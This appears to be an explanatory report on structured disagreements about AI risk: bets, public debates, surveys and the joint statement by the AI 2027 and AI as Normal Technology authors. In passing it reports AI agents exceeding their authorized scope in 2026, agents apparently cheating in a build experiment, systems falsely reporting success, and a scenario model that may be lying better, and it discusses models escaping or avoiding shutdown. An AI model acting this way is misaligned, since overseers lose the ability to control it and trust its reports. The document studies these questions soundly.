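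This account is fairly hopeful, since it implies that the gap would narrow once a real incident had happened and both sides could examine it. The participants' comments on the METR question are less encouraging. Three people in the concerned group reacted differently to the possibility that evaluators would find the three dangerous abilities. Xander would have gone from 35% to 45%, because it would mean that powerful AI was coming sooner. Zoe would have been slightly less worried, because it would mean that the evaluators were good enough to catch the problem in time. Riley could see both effects and didn't know which was bigger.

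Both sides can also read the pauses of 2026 as support for their views. A company that stops work when its agents misbehave fits the collective sense of self-preservation that Blake, a skeptic, was counting on. Teshi, from the concerned group, had called the leading laboratories reckless, and could point out that the agents misbehaved first and that the companies themselves decided when to start again. A voluntary pause is also weak evidence against Zoe's point about competition, since a company can drop it when a rival catches up. A better test of these views would be how long companies hold back when doing so hurts them.

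The mathematical results have already had this kind of reception in print, though the argument is about progress, not extinction. Quanta Magazine described the Navier–Stokes proof as possibly a turning point in how mathematicians tackle difficult problems. But many of the mathematicians at a Royal Society meeting in London on 29 October criticized AI companies for publishing nearly impenetrable papers and keeping details secret, which they thought risked creating an illusion of progress. The five physicists who vouched for the Yang–Mills result wrote that they "do not claim to fully understand" its 1,147-page proof.

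Someone worried about losing control of AI could see that remark as an early case of people relying on work they can't follow. A skeptic could reply that the physicists didn't need to follow it, because they had a checker they trusted and only had to confirm that it was checking the right statement. That reply seems mostly right for mathematics, but much less convincing for an agent working on a company's computers, because nobody has an equivalent of Lean for checking what such an agent is trying to do.

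## Paired conversations, a wager and a public debate

Two writers who both fear AI had agreed on a prediction with an earlier deadline than FRI's 2030 questions, and that one has resolved.

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and is among the most pessimistic writers on AI. Paul Christiano is one of the five alignment researchers whose estimates FRI used as a crux. Both thought AI might destroy humanity, but they disagreed about how abruptly it would become that powerful. Christiano expected AI to transform the economy well before anyone built a superintelligence, because weaker systems would come first and people would put them to use. Yudkowsky thought the world could look fairly ordinary until AI suddenly pulled far ahead of people. If Christiano is right, there should be time to learn from smaller failures, but there may be none if Yudkowsky is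 right.

### Looking for something to bet on

On 14 September 2021, Yudkowsky commented live on Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*, and the two then debated it in a text chat. MIRI (2021) released the transcript that November. The two men discussed the past at length, including whether AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, had been a sudden jump. But they found it much harder to name a future event to which they would give clearly different probabilities.

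Yudkowsky proposed several bets on events that he thought more likely on Christiano's view than on his own. The events were ordinary competent programmers earning $10 million a year, somebody spending $10 trillion to train a single model, and the world economy doubling within four years before the world ended. Christiano didn't expect many programmers to earn that much, and he thought the $10 trillion model would come only after humanity had faced the danger from misaligned AI. He was happy to bet on growth, but Yudkowsky could win that bet only once the end of the world looked less than four years away, for example if the economy grew by 50% in a year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Christiano admitted that this payout date made the bet unsatisfying.

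They also looked for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that he too could risk a surprising prediction. Christiano reported that they couldn't find "any clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days".

The two theories differ most about the last few years before superintelligence and are compatible with much the same events until then. Yudkowsky also held that the path to superintelligence is hard to predict, a view that tends to produce forecasts so spread out that no single event counts strongly against them. FRI found something similar in 2022, when the people most and least worried about AI gave close answers on 45 shorter-run indicators.

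### The Olympiad wager

The one usable disagreement they found was about the International Mathematical Olympiad. After looking up past problems and medal thresholds, Christiano gave a 4% chance that an AI system would solve the hardest problem at one of the contests from 2022 to 2025. He gave 8% for a gold medal, which doesn't always require solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky had said "at least 16%". The terms in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022) required the system to be built before the contest and to work within its time limits. Yudkowsky didn't revise his figure, so Christiano treated it as exactly 16%.

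They staked credibility instead of money, and Christiano measured it in bits. One bit is enough evidence to double the odds of one view against another. Yudkowsky thought a gold medal was twice as likely as Christiano did (16% against 8%), so he would gain one bit if it happened. If it didn't, Christiano would gain only about an eighth of a bit, because his probability for that outcome was only about 1.1 times Yudkowsky's (92% against 84%). By his own forecast, each man could expect to gain only about a twentieth of a bit. That was a small gain for months of argument, and Christiano wrote that a bigger portfolio of bets would have been better.

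He also said in advance how a gold medal would change his views. His probability of transformative AI by 2040 might rise from 25% to 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very rapid rise to superhuman ability, from 30% to 50%. For the 2040 figures to be consistent, the lack of a gold medal should have lowered his 25% to about 24%. The result was therefore a crux for him, but he expected it to change his views much only about one time in twelve.

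Christiano said the wager mainly tested his intuition about a field he had never worked in. AI theorem proving had hardly any trend to extrapolate, and few companies had invested in it. A surprise there would therefore be weak evidence about his main claim, that progress is smooth in areas where many people compete and a lot of money is at stake.

Some readers thought a gold medal might not be much evidence even of mathematical ability. One, who had served on the jury of a competition considered harder than the Olympiad, pointed out that some years' problems suit brute-force calculation. He thought a specialized program might have scored 35 of the 42 points in 2015 without any of the ability needed for the sixth problem. Christiano agreed that a program could win gold this way in a lucky year.

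AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, and they were general language models, so this worry mostly came to nothing. The terms were still in some doubt because both men had at times said "by the end of 2025". In a comment on the Manifold prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, Christiano seems to have asked for the stricter reading, which required a system built before the contest. The market resolved to yes, and according to a reader of his post, he confirmed the result.

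Yudkowsky won the bet and the one bit at stake, so someone who had trusted the two men equally, and knew nothing else about them, should now favour him by two to one. Christiano originally suggested weights like these, but moved them to a footnote after a reader objected that they were far too strong, partly because neither man had thought about the question for long. Christiano's probability was close to the 8.6% that experts gave in FRI's 2022 tournament, and well above the superforecasters' 2.3%.

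The result less clearly supports Yudkowsky on abruptness. AI systems had reached silver-medal standard in July 2024, a year before gold. Christiano had described such a sequence as unsurprising, and it looks like the gradual improvement he believes in, only earlier than he expected. On that reading, the medal is decent evidence that powerful AI will come sooner and rather poor evidence of a sudden takeoff, despite what Christiano said beforehand about going from 30% to 50%. After the result, one reader wrote that they had "lost track of what the actual generating models of this disagreement were".

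### The Munk Debate

Three weeks after FRI's 2023 collaboration ended, four scientists debated the motion "Be it resolved, AI research and development poses an existential threat" before a paying audience in Toronto. According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Yoshua Bengio of the Mila institute and Max Tegmark of MIT spoke for the motion, and Yann LeCun of Meta and Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute spoke against it. Each gave a six-minute opening statement and a short rebuttal. They then held about 40 minutes of open discussion before the closing statements.

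| | For the motion | Against |
|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 67% | 33% |
| After the debate | 64% | 36% |

Munk Debates awards victory to the side that gains the most support, so LeCun and Mitchell won with 36% of the vote. The result is uncertain because the voting system broke down at the end and the organisers collected the closing votes by email. Von Wendt (2023), in *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, noted that nobody outside the organisation knew how many people had replied. The organisers had first shown a closing vote of 61% to 39%, and a reader of his post reported the corrected figures. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives only the three-point swing.

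The three-point swing is a net change, since people who switched in opposite directions cancel out. It therefore doesn't support the claim in a Munk Debates news item (2023) that only 3% of the audience changed their opinions. If the same people voted both times, anywhere from 3% to 69% of them could have switched sides. Before the debate, 92% had said they were willing to change their minds, but the number who did is unknown.

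The votes would be hard to interpret even if the system had worked, because the motion gave no probability and no date. Gus, the skeptic in FRI's study who called a 1% risk high, could reasonably have voted for it, while someone else with the same estimate could have voted against it. FRI's participants at least knew which event they were forecasting and by when.

Scoring by swing also gives speakers different goals from participants in an adversarial collaboration. They gain nothing by conceding a good point, and the organisers don't ask what would change their minds. They also have no reason to reveal disagreements within their own team, although LeCun and Mitchell disagreed about a lot. By von Wendt's account, LeCun thought superhuman AI was possible but that people would build it to be docile, while Mitchell didn't expect it in the foreseeable future. News that such a system was close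 should have changed Mitchell's view much more than LeCun's, so a moderator looking for cruxes would have separated their arguments at once. Von Wendt suspected that the contrast helped their side, because LeCun seemed moderate next to Mitchell.

Von Wendt, who said he was heavily biased towards Bengio and Tegmark, suggested pairing Bengio with someone more extreme, such as Yudkowsky, to make Bengio look moderate in turn. The format encourages this kind of tactic, which might well win votes but wouldn't help anyone find out who is right. Even careful viewers came away with errors. Von Wendt first recorded Bengio as putting the risk of catastrophe at 10% to 50%, and Bengio had to explain that the figure referred to superhuman AI and came from a show of hands at a workshop.

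One reader who sided with LeCun and Mitchell said the debate moved him towards Bengio, mostly because he already knew and agreed with everything LeCun and Mitchell said. How people respond to a debate may depend on which arguments are new to them, and vote totals can't show that.

### Who moved in a Harvard audience

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of the audience at a Harvard book talk on 11 March 2026. The book was *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, using counterarguments gathered from colleagues and people in AI safety. A short session of audience questions followed. The speaker and the moderator therefore wrote the study themselves, and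 Soares had a book to promote.

Before and after the event, survey respondents estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", assuming that companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. About 180 people came, and Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89. The mean estimate of these 89, calculated from the midpoints of the ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved up one range, from 40–60% to 60–80%. Most people (54) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and 6 lowered it.

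| How much they had read or heard before | People | Raised | Lowered | Mean change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 9 | 0 | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 12 | 3 | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 7 | 1 | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0 | 2 | −4 |

The table leaves out one person who had heard nothing about the subject. The groups started with similar estimates, so by the end the newcomers were more worried than the experts.

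Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts could engage better with the counterarguments, for example that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human data. That may be true, but only two experts changed their estimates, and Kestin and Soares call the evidence weak. A simpler explanation for all the results in the table is that people who already know an argument have little reason to change their estimate when they hear it again, however good it is. This also helps explain why forecasts moved so little in FRI's 2023 study, where many of the concerned participants worked on the subject and most of the skeptics had already spent months on it in the 2022 tournament.

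The newcomers' 12 points are a poor measure of the argument's strength. They had just listened to an author make his case and may have felt some pressure to agree, although the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares didn't survey a comparison group or ask again weeks later. They asked about prior reading only after the event, so people impressed by the talk may have rated their earlier knowledge lower. The audience had also chosen to attend, and it was far more worried at the start than AI researchers, whose median answer to a similar question in 2023 was 5%.

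Confidence also rose, by 0.3 on a five-point scale overall and by 0.8 among those who had known only a little. Kestin and Soares see this as a sign that people really updated their beliefs. But an hour with a persuasive speaker would probably make newcomers more confident whether or not he was right, and hearing a strong opponent the following week might have lowered their confidence.

### Cotra and Narayanan

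*Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* is a conversation between Ajeya Cotra and Arvind Narayanan that *Asterisk* magazine published in April 2025. Cotra was then an adviser at Open Philanthropy who worked on how to anticipate extremely advanced AI. Narayanan is a computer scientist at Princeton and a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*. They spent most of the conversation asking what evidence would distinguish between their views.

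Narayanan claimed that the outside world limits how fast AI can develop. An AI system that books travel has to learn from its failures, which takes time, and people don't want to be the ones whose bookings fail. Cotra's main doubt was that training on games, code and simulations might carry over well to messy real tasks, which would let developers skip much of that slow learning. She also worried that companies might use AI mostly to speed up AI research and put little effort into products, so the rest of the world would see few effects until very capable systems arrived.

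Narayanan named an unusual number of things that would move him:

- An agent that could shop or plan a wedding reliably, even if it was too slow and expensive to sell. He called this "super convincing", because he didn't expect cost to remain a barrier for long.
- A real-world skill, such as driving or drafting a legal complaint after talking to the client, that developers had built mostly in a laboratory.
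- Records from inside AI companies showing that staff deferred to AI systems across many areas, including purchasing and large payments. This would "substantially change" his views on much of what they had discussed.
- Evidence that better AI was helping computer attackers more than defenders. That would convince him there was a level of capability at which developers should consider braking.

Cotra then asked Narayanan to consider a more extreme case, in which by 2025 or 2026 a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box, could send emails and book flights, and was good enough that he would want to use it. Narayanan said this would "definitely be a big shift". He said people had expected such agents within a week of GPT-4's release, but half a dozen obstacles had since become clear, including unreliability, cost, and prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack an AI system).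 If developers overcame all of these within a year or two, even for one application, he would want to understand how, and it would significantly change his evaluation.

By late 2026 that period was nearly over, and neither of them appears to have declared the test passed or failed. The year's mathematical proofs don't help much in judging it, because Narayanan's point was that AI does best where mistakes do little harm. A checker can reject a wrong proof, but an assistant that books the wrong flight has already spent the money. The 2026 cases of agents exceeding their authority are more relevant, since an assistant with access to someone's email and bank card mustn't do that. They suggest that reliability was still a problem, though the agents were the companies' own and not consumer products. The test probably remains unmet, but the standard was whether Narayanan and many others would want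 to use the assistant, so his own verdict would count for more than any benchmark.

He would not have seen that as a defect. He told Cotra that forecasters end up asking very narrow questions because they insist on clear yes-or-no answers. He preferred to compare whole worldviews against a collection of indicators and let people judge which fits better. FRI's experience partly supports him, since several of its carefully worded questions have become matters of judgement anyway. The drawback, which Kahneman noticed in his own marriage, is that judges with their own theories to defend can usually find a reason why the result fits.

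The conversation was friendlier than most debates, but only Narayanan committed to anything like a test. Cotra was much less explicit about her cruxes. She named transfer as the thing to watch, and said that a world in which AI needed billions of examples for each job would be much safer, because the main harms would first appear in smaller forms. She would presumably be reassured if AI systems kept failing at tasks outside their training, but she never said what result would lower her estimate of the risk, or by how much, and Narayanan didn't press her.

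They also disagreed about what a well-known warning sign would mean. Cotra wanted to know how well AI systems could learn to survive in the wild, make money and avoid shutdown, much the same abilities as in FRI's METR question. Narayanan thought everyone should assume that every model can escape and copy itself, and build defences that don't depend on models lacking that ability. Someone who already plans for this would learn little from an evaluator's finding that a model had done it.

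Cotra got further by removing Narayanan's alternatives to a pause one at a time. She asked whether he would support a pause if a trial showed that AI could talk random high-school students through making smallpox. He hoped earlier tests would give warning, and he preferred to control the supply of materials. She asked him to suppose that the warning hadn't come and the supply controls weren't ready. Narayanan then accepted that some version of a pause could be justified under two conditions that could be checked: the evidence was strong, and attackers couldn't simply turn to freely available models.

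They agreed most easily about transparency. Cotra wanted outsiders to know how AI companies use their systems internally, and Narayanan strongly supported this because it would restrict companies much less than limits on freely available models would. Transparency would also show Cotra whether a sudden acceleration had begun and give Narayanan the gradual warning his argument relies on.

The conversation doesn't seem to have changed Cotra's overall view. In an interview with Wiblin recorded that October, she argued that an "intelligence explosion", in which AI automates AI research and progress speeds up dramatically, might be approaching. She had also noticed that people's views on AI risk closely match how much they expect AI to accelerate science and technology, and that experts' expectations differ by a factor of 1,000.

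## The joint statement by the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In November 2025, seven months after Narayanan's conversation with Cotra appeared, Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor signed the joint statement with Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen, who had written *AI 2027* with two colleagues and expect AI to develop much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor do. The statement lists eleven points of agreement. The first five are mostly forecasts for the next few years, and the other six are mostly recommendations for companies and governments.

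### Two accounts from April 2025

Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027* as a story about OpenBrain, a fictional American company that builds AI systems mainly to speed up its own AI research. They measure the speed-up with a multiplier. A multiplier of 1.5 means OpenBrain improves its training methods as much in one week as it otherwise would in a week and a half. In their view, better training methods account for about half of AI progress, and the other half comes from extra computing power, which keeps growing at its usual rate. A multiplier of 10 therefore makes overall progress only about five times as fast.

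In the story, the multiplier rises from 1.5 in early 2026 to 4 in March 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September. The March figure looks low, since OpenBrain by then has the equivalent of 50,000 copies of the best human coder working at 30 times human speed. Kokotajlo and colleagues kept it down because they expected bottlenecks and diminishing returns. Sceptics point to the same obstacles but think they are larger. By December 2027 the company has AI that is much better than the best human at every cognitive task.

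The AI 2027 team thought 2027 was the most likely single year for this, but they spread more than half of the probability over the years after it. At publication, Kokotajlo's median was 2028, and Lifland's and Larsen's were 2031. So many readers had missed this distinction that the team added a note about it to the scenario in November 2025.

Kapoor and Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, published by coincidence two weeks after *AI 2027*, describes a much slower course. It separates the invention of new AI methods from the development of products, their adoption by people and firms, and diffusion, the spread of a technology through society. Each stage has its own speed limit, and developers need lessons from the later stages to make progress on the earlier ones. The program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades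 because developers could gather driving data only as fast as safety allowed. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until factory owners learned to redesign their buildings and working practices around it.

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to transform the economy over decades, with people in control throughout. They describe this as partly a prediction and partly a recommendation, whereas Kokotajlo's team claimed only to predict. The Second Thoughts blog post *Lab vs. Life*, which Kapoor and Narayanan checked in draft, summarizes their view as one prediction and one choice. The prediction is that there is no fast route to AI so general and capable that it stops behaving like earlier technologies. The choice is that people will keep supervising AI and won't skimp on safety. The blogger notes that the two are connected, because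 very capable AI would make it more tempting to stop supervising.

### Two days without a disagreement

By September 2025, Kapoor had debated both Kokotajlo and Lifland in public, and Narayanan had debated Kokotajlo. In a guide to their view on their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that they had taken part in eight to ten moderated conversations over the past year. They preferred these to exchanging essays because people can ask stupid questions in a private conversation if they know it will be edited before publication.

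Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had replied at length to *AI as Normal Technology*, and Kapoor and Narayanan felt that he had mostly talked past them. Alexander thought the argument depended on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and he was surprised that they had barely mentioned it. They had said little about it because they thought it wouldn't matter much. In their view, the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the system, so a better design can't remove them. The two sides also misunderstood each other about whether AI could far outdo people at predicting elections. Alexander argued that nothing in evolution would have pushed human forecasting to its limit, but Kapoor and Narayanan had meant trained teams with computers, whose ability improves as their tools do.

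In the guide they also explained why attempts to find a "middle ground" between the two works usually fail. Each work rests on its own account of how technology changes society, so combining pieces of both may produce a view that contradicts itself. They concluded that if they were wrong, they were more likely to be wrong "wholesale" than slightly wrong. The *AI 2027* team often asked them what the world would look like in 2027, and they answered that it would look much like 2025. When asked about 2035 or 2045, they declined to give a scenario because they thought the answer depended on what people and institutions chose to do. This makes their long-run view harder to test than that of *AI 2027*, although Narayanan had given Cotra several near-term results that would change his mind.

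Kapoor and Narayanan cared more about agreeing on policy than on beliefs, and they were already working on a joint statement. Work on it had begun in July 2025 at a workshop at Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Participants included Larsen, Kapoor and Nicholas Carlini, a computer security researcher who works on AI. The group spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the near future and was surprised to find none. Carlini then wrote a first draft from his conversations with both sides, there and elsewhere, and the others rewrote it until they were satisfied that it represented their views.

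Carlini brought the group together, but he wasn't an arbiter in the sense of the 2001 protocol, and nobody had to name a result that would change their mind. Alexander and Romeo Dean, the other two members of the *AI 2027* team, did not sign the statement.

The search at the workshop failed in much the same way as Yudkowsky and Christiano's search for bets, and FRI had found a similar overlap in 2022. But the two sides did have near-term disagreements. In AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests. Alexander disputed both predictions. Researchers could test either within a few years, but neither is among the eleven points.

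### The five forecasts

The signatories use "strong AGI" to mean AI systems that are something like "humans in the cloud". These systems would learn, adapt to new situations, work on their own and coordinate with one another at least as well as top humans, and would do virtually everything people can do, but faster and more cheaply.

They first agree that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists. When AI takes over a task, the people who did it will probably be able to move to another, and some other part of the work will then limit the overall pace. Industries will hand over tasks slowly as they come to trust the systems. Kokotajlo's team added in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat before the first strong AGI, especially if AI takes a long time to go from matching top humans at most jobs to matching them at nearly all jobs.

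The second point is that AI would not be normal if somebody developed and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view would then have failed or stopped being useful. They don't expect this to happen, because they think a laboratory can't produce strong AGI by, say, training larger language models, and that developers would also need feedback from the real world, which takes time to collect. Kokotajlo's team thinks today's systems are early signs of strong AGI and that progress will speed up dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. They think this will more likely than not happen within a decade.

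In the third point, the signatories expect most existing benchmarks to saturate in the next few years. A benchmark saturates when AI systems match or beat human experts on all of it. The signatories also call it "possible" that by 2027 or 2028 a single AI system will saturate every capability benchmark cited in the technical reports for GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. This is a much weaker claim than the point's heading suggests. The benchmarks include SWE-bench, which consists of software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, which consists of very hard exam questions. The signatories think the same could happen to ARC-AGI, a series of puzzles that many people treat as a test of general intelligence.

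The two sides disagree about what benchmark saturation would mean. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that benchmarks measure what people think they measure. Their standard example is GPT-4, which reportedly scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam. The score is weak evidence that it could practise law, because the exam mostly tests knowledge, which language models are good at recalling. So they don't expect a superhuman score on SWE-bench to mean that AI can replace software engineers, and they think people will outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least the next 50 years. Kokotajlo's team agrees there is a gap between scores and usefulness but thinks it is smaller. They regard some benchmarks, such as RE-Bench, as important evidence of how close companies are to automating AI research.

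By contrast, the fourth point is that none of the signatories would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris on an ordinary website by the end of 2029. They are comparing it with a travel agent, who may choose a flight you dislike but won't send you to London by accident. An AI system might get distracted by the page, fail to book anything, and then report that it had succeeded. The main reason AI might remain unreliable is the long tail of rare errors. As a hypothetical example, a system that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete only about 60% of 50-step bookings without a mistake. Kokotajlo's team thinks developers will fix these flaws within ten years and plausibly within five, while Kapoor and Narayanan think it will take much longer.

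The fourth point also includes a forecast that strong AGI will probably not arrive before 2029. Both sides expect that in early 2029 most people will still have jobs and AI will not be able to discover new science independently. Kokotajlo's team agrees "only barely". By the time of the statement, their median forecasts for strong AGI had moved later, to 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

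The fifth point is that AI will matter at least as much as the internet. Kapoor and Narayanan expect it to automate most cognitive tasks in the long run, just as machines now do most physical work, but they also expect that people will still have plenty to do, including controlling AI and deciding how to use it. Kokotajlo's team thinks AI will be comparable to the internet only briefly, before it becomes more important than any earlier technology.

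### What strong AGI has to mean

The first two points depend on the definition of strong AGI, so each side concedes less than it seems to. Kapoor and Narayanan usually argue that people will keep working because, as machines take over some tasks, people move to others, including tasks that don't exist yet. But strong AGI would by definition be better than people at moving to new tasks, so this argument fails if such a system exists. The second point therefore follows almost directly from the definition, and it doesn't bring the two sides closer on how likely strong AGI is.

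The two sides disagree about when it will arrive, if ever. Kokotajlo's team gives medians between 2030 and 2035. Kapoor and Narayanan expect people to outperform AI in many jobs for at least 50 years, which would mean that nothing meets the definition before about 2075. The two sides are therefore at least 40 years apart, and the timing determines which of the first two points applies.

The claim that strong AGI will "probably not" arrive before 2029 hides this difference. Someone with a median of 2030 might give it a 40% chance by then, and someone who expects it after 2075 might give it less than 1%. (These numbers are invented, since nobody gave probabilities for 2029.) Both could honestly sign the statement, even though the first person's odds are more than 60 times the second's. FRI's practice of asking everyone for a number would have shown the gap.

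The two sides might not even agree on whether strong AGI had arrived. In a separate essay, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that a definition of AGI based on outperforming people at their jobs describes the state of the world, not an AI system. Whether AI can outperform a medical researcher, for example, depends partly on whether society lets AI run large experiments on people, which they think it shouldn't. They also thought nobody could be sure a system could do most human work until firms had tried it everywhere. In the joint statement, they repeat this argument briefly and call strong AGI a joint property of a system and its environment.

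Kokotajlo's team could reply that a system can have an ability before anyone deploys it, just as a surgeon is still able to operate when no hospital will employ her. Strong AGI could then exist inside a company for months before any outsider could tell. Kapoor and Narayanan wouldn't count a system as strong AGI if it had not yet been widely deployed. If a company announced strong AGI in 2030, the signatories could all accept its test results and still disagree about whether the second point applied.

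The *AI 2027* scenario also fits the first point badly. In the scenario's June 2027, OpenBrain's best human researchers still contribute ideas that the AI systems lack, and research would slow by half without people. By the strict definition, the company doesn't have strong AGI yet. But its research on training methods is already moving at ten times the normal speed, whereas according to the joint statement, research speeds up "but not dramatically so" before strong AGI. The footnote about AI ceasing to be normal a little early allows for this, but it also means that for Kokotajlo's team the normal period could end well before the threshold both sides agreed on.

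A poster on the Effective Altruism Forum, in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, understood Narayanan to expect gradual progress over the next few decades to AGI or something very similar. If that is right, the two sides differ mainly about speed, and "normal" is a strange word for the result. Kapoor and Narayanan answer that they don't claim to see that far. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have thought about an industrial world but couldn't have predicted computers.

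### The six precautions

The signatories agree that alignment is unsolved (point six). They expect AI systems to remain misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss, so they want people to treat every system as possibly misaligned and give no system enough power to cause a catastrophe. They also support more alignment research.

The two sides disagree about how much the alignment problem matters. In their guide, AI as Normal Technology, Kapoor and Narayanan wrote that controlling AI without aligning it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They argue that a badly behaved system will fail early. For example, people will stop using a shopping robot that steals paperclips because its owner asked for them quickly, long before anyone trusts it with something important. They consider deception by AI systems an engineering problem that developers can tackle partly with other AI systems.

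Kokotajlo's team accepts this for weaker AI, but expects such controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. In *AI 2027*, one of OpenBrain's systems lies less often after honesty training, and the researchers can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying. A system like that would pass the early tests that Kapoor and Narayanan rely on. Which side is right depends on how well people can check the work of a system that outperforms them.

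Point seven is that present AI systems must not have autonomous control over critical systems, such as nuclear weapons, data centres, technology companies or government decisions. Kokotajlo's team, though more worried about AI, thinks it may eventually make sense to hand over important decisions once developers have rigorously shown that a system is aligned or under adequate control, which they say nobody is close to doing. Kapoor and Narayanan want people to stay in charge permanently, and they predict that a growing share of human work will be controlling AI.

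Neither side attached a reservation to point eight or point nine. Point eight would require developers of the most advanced systems to disclose their safety measures and let independent auditors test systems during and after training. The signatories also want stronger protection for whistleblowers and legal safe harbours for outside researchers. In point nine, they call on governments to build enough technical expertise to follow the industry, evaluate models that affect national security, and coordinate defences that AI companies can't provide on their own.

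The two sides probably want these things for different reasons. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its best system to itself, and only a small circle of staff and officials knows what it can do. The company has promised to share its models with British government testers before deployment but doesn't count internal use as deployment, so the testers learn nothing. Auditing during training directly addresses this problem. Kapoor and Narayanan care more about what they call resilience, society's ability to cope with surprises. A government that understands AI helps with that even if no company ever has a dangerous secret.

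Point ten is that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good. People benefit as they use it, defenders can use it against cyberattacks, and everyone learns its strengths and weaknesses. The signatories' one caveat is that they don't recommend pushing AI into everything as fast as possible. Kapoor and Narayanan could easily agree to this point, because they already believe that AI does nearly all of its good and harm through use. It is a larger admission for Kokotajlo's team, since people who fear AI might be expected to want less of it. It still fits their scenario, in which the danger comes mainly from systems that the company hasn't released. Wider use of ordinary AI would at least show the public what was coming.

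The last point is that a secret intelligence explosion, or anything like one, would be bad and that governments should watch for it. Kokotajlo's team expects AI that automates AI research to cause such an explosion. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a lack of real-world data and other outside limits to hold it back. But they have written that their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement happens, so they also have reason to want early warning. Both sides want the public to learn quickly about AI capabilities, the rules companies try to instil in their models, and safety incidents.

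The list omits the policies on which the two views conflict most. Kapoor and Narayanan had already explained why compromise on these is unlikely. Restricting who can obtain powerful models might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power in a few companies, which is the kind of harm they fear most. Making models freely available would spread that power, but might release a system that nobody can control. A government could adopt the statement's precautions without deciding which danger is greater, so they are a sensible place to start, though Kapoor and Narayanan warned that even the "easy" policies would be a huge challenge in practice.

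### The shared forecasts in late 2026

Most of the deadlines in the joint statement are still some way off, but a few of the forecasts have already met some evidence.

| Shared forecast | Period | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| One AI system could saturate all the listed benchmarks | By 2027 or 2028 | Well on the way |
| AI might still fail at tasks like booking a flight | To the end of 2029 | Undecided |
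| AI won't work on its own for long periods | Until strong AGI | In trouble |
| AI won't independently discover new science | To early 2029 | Disputed |
| AI will go on being misaligned in ways that evaluations miss | No end date | Looks right |

The last row needs little discussion. The agents that went beyond their authorized scope in 2026 came from leading companies that evaluate their systems.

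The ARC-AGI benchmarks show how fast saturation can happen. Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version in July 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The third version, a set of interactive puzzles that people can all solve, came out in March 2026, when the best AI system scored about 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30% on it. In September, the foundation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reported that this newer model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. The signatories count a benchmark as saturated only if the system matches human experts, and they expected this to happen without tuning a model to each task. GPT-6 Astra comes close to saturating the third version if OpenAI's features count as part of the system, but is well short if they don't.

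In February 2026, OpenAI audited 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 SWE-bench problems. It found that at least 59.4% of them, or 82 problems, had faulty tests that reject correct solutions, and that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports this in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) and now rates the benchmark as flawed. The audit partly supports Kapoor and Narayanan's doubts about benchmarks, but they mainly worry that scores make AI look more useful than it is, and faulty tests make it look worse. A benchmark with such errors may never saturate, however good AI becomes at programming.

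Nobody has announced a result that would settle the flight-booking forecast. The signatories said only that failure wouldn't surprise them, so even perfect flight booking by 2028 wouldn't prove them wrong. In a 2024 essay on AI products, Kapoor and Narayanan argued that an AI travel agent that books the right destination 90% of the time is capable but not reliable, and that the methods that get developers to 90% are unlikely to get them to 100%. A year of high benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence about this forecast, since most benchmarks measure how often a system succeeds and not how badly it fails.

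In their first point, the signatories wrote that AI before strong AGI would mostly be a tool and "won't be capable of operating autonomously for long periods". In May 2026, Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues examined Google's claim that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. They objected that the single prompt Google described ran to many thousands of lines, that the agents had apparently cheated in an earlier run, and that Google hadn't released the code. Even so, they wrote that the experiment added to "mounting evidence" that agents could work almost unaided on certain kinds of tasks for very long periods without getting stuck.

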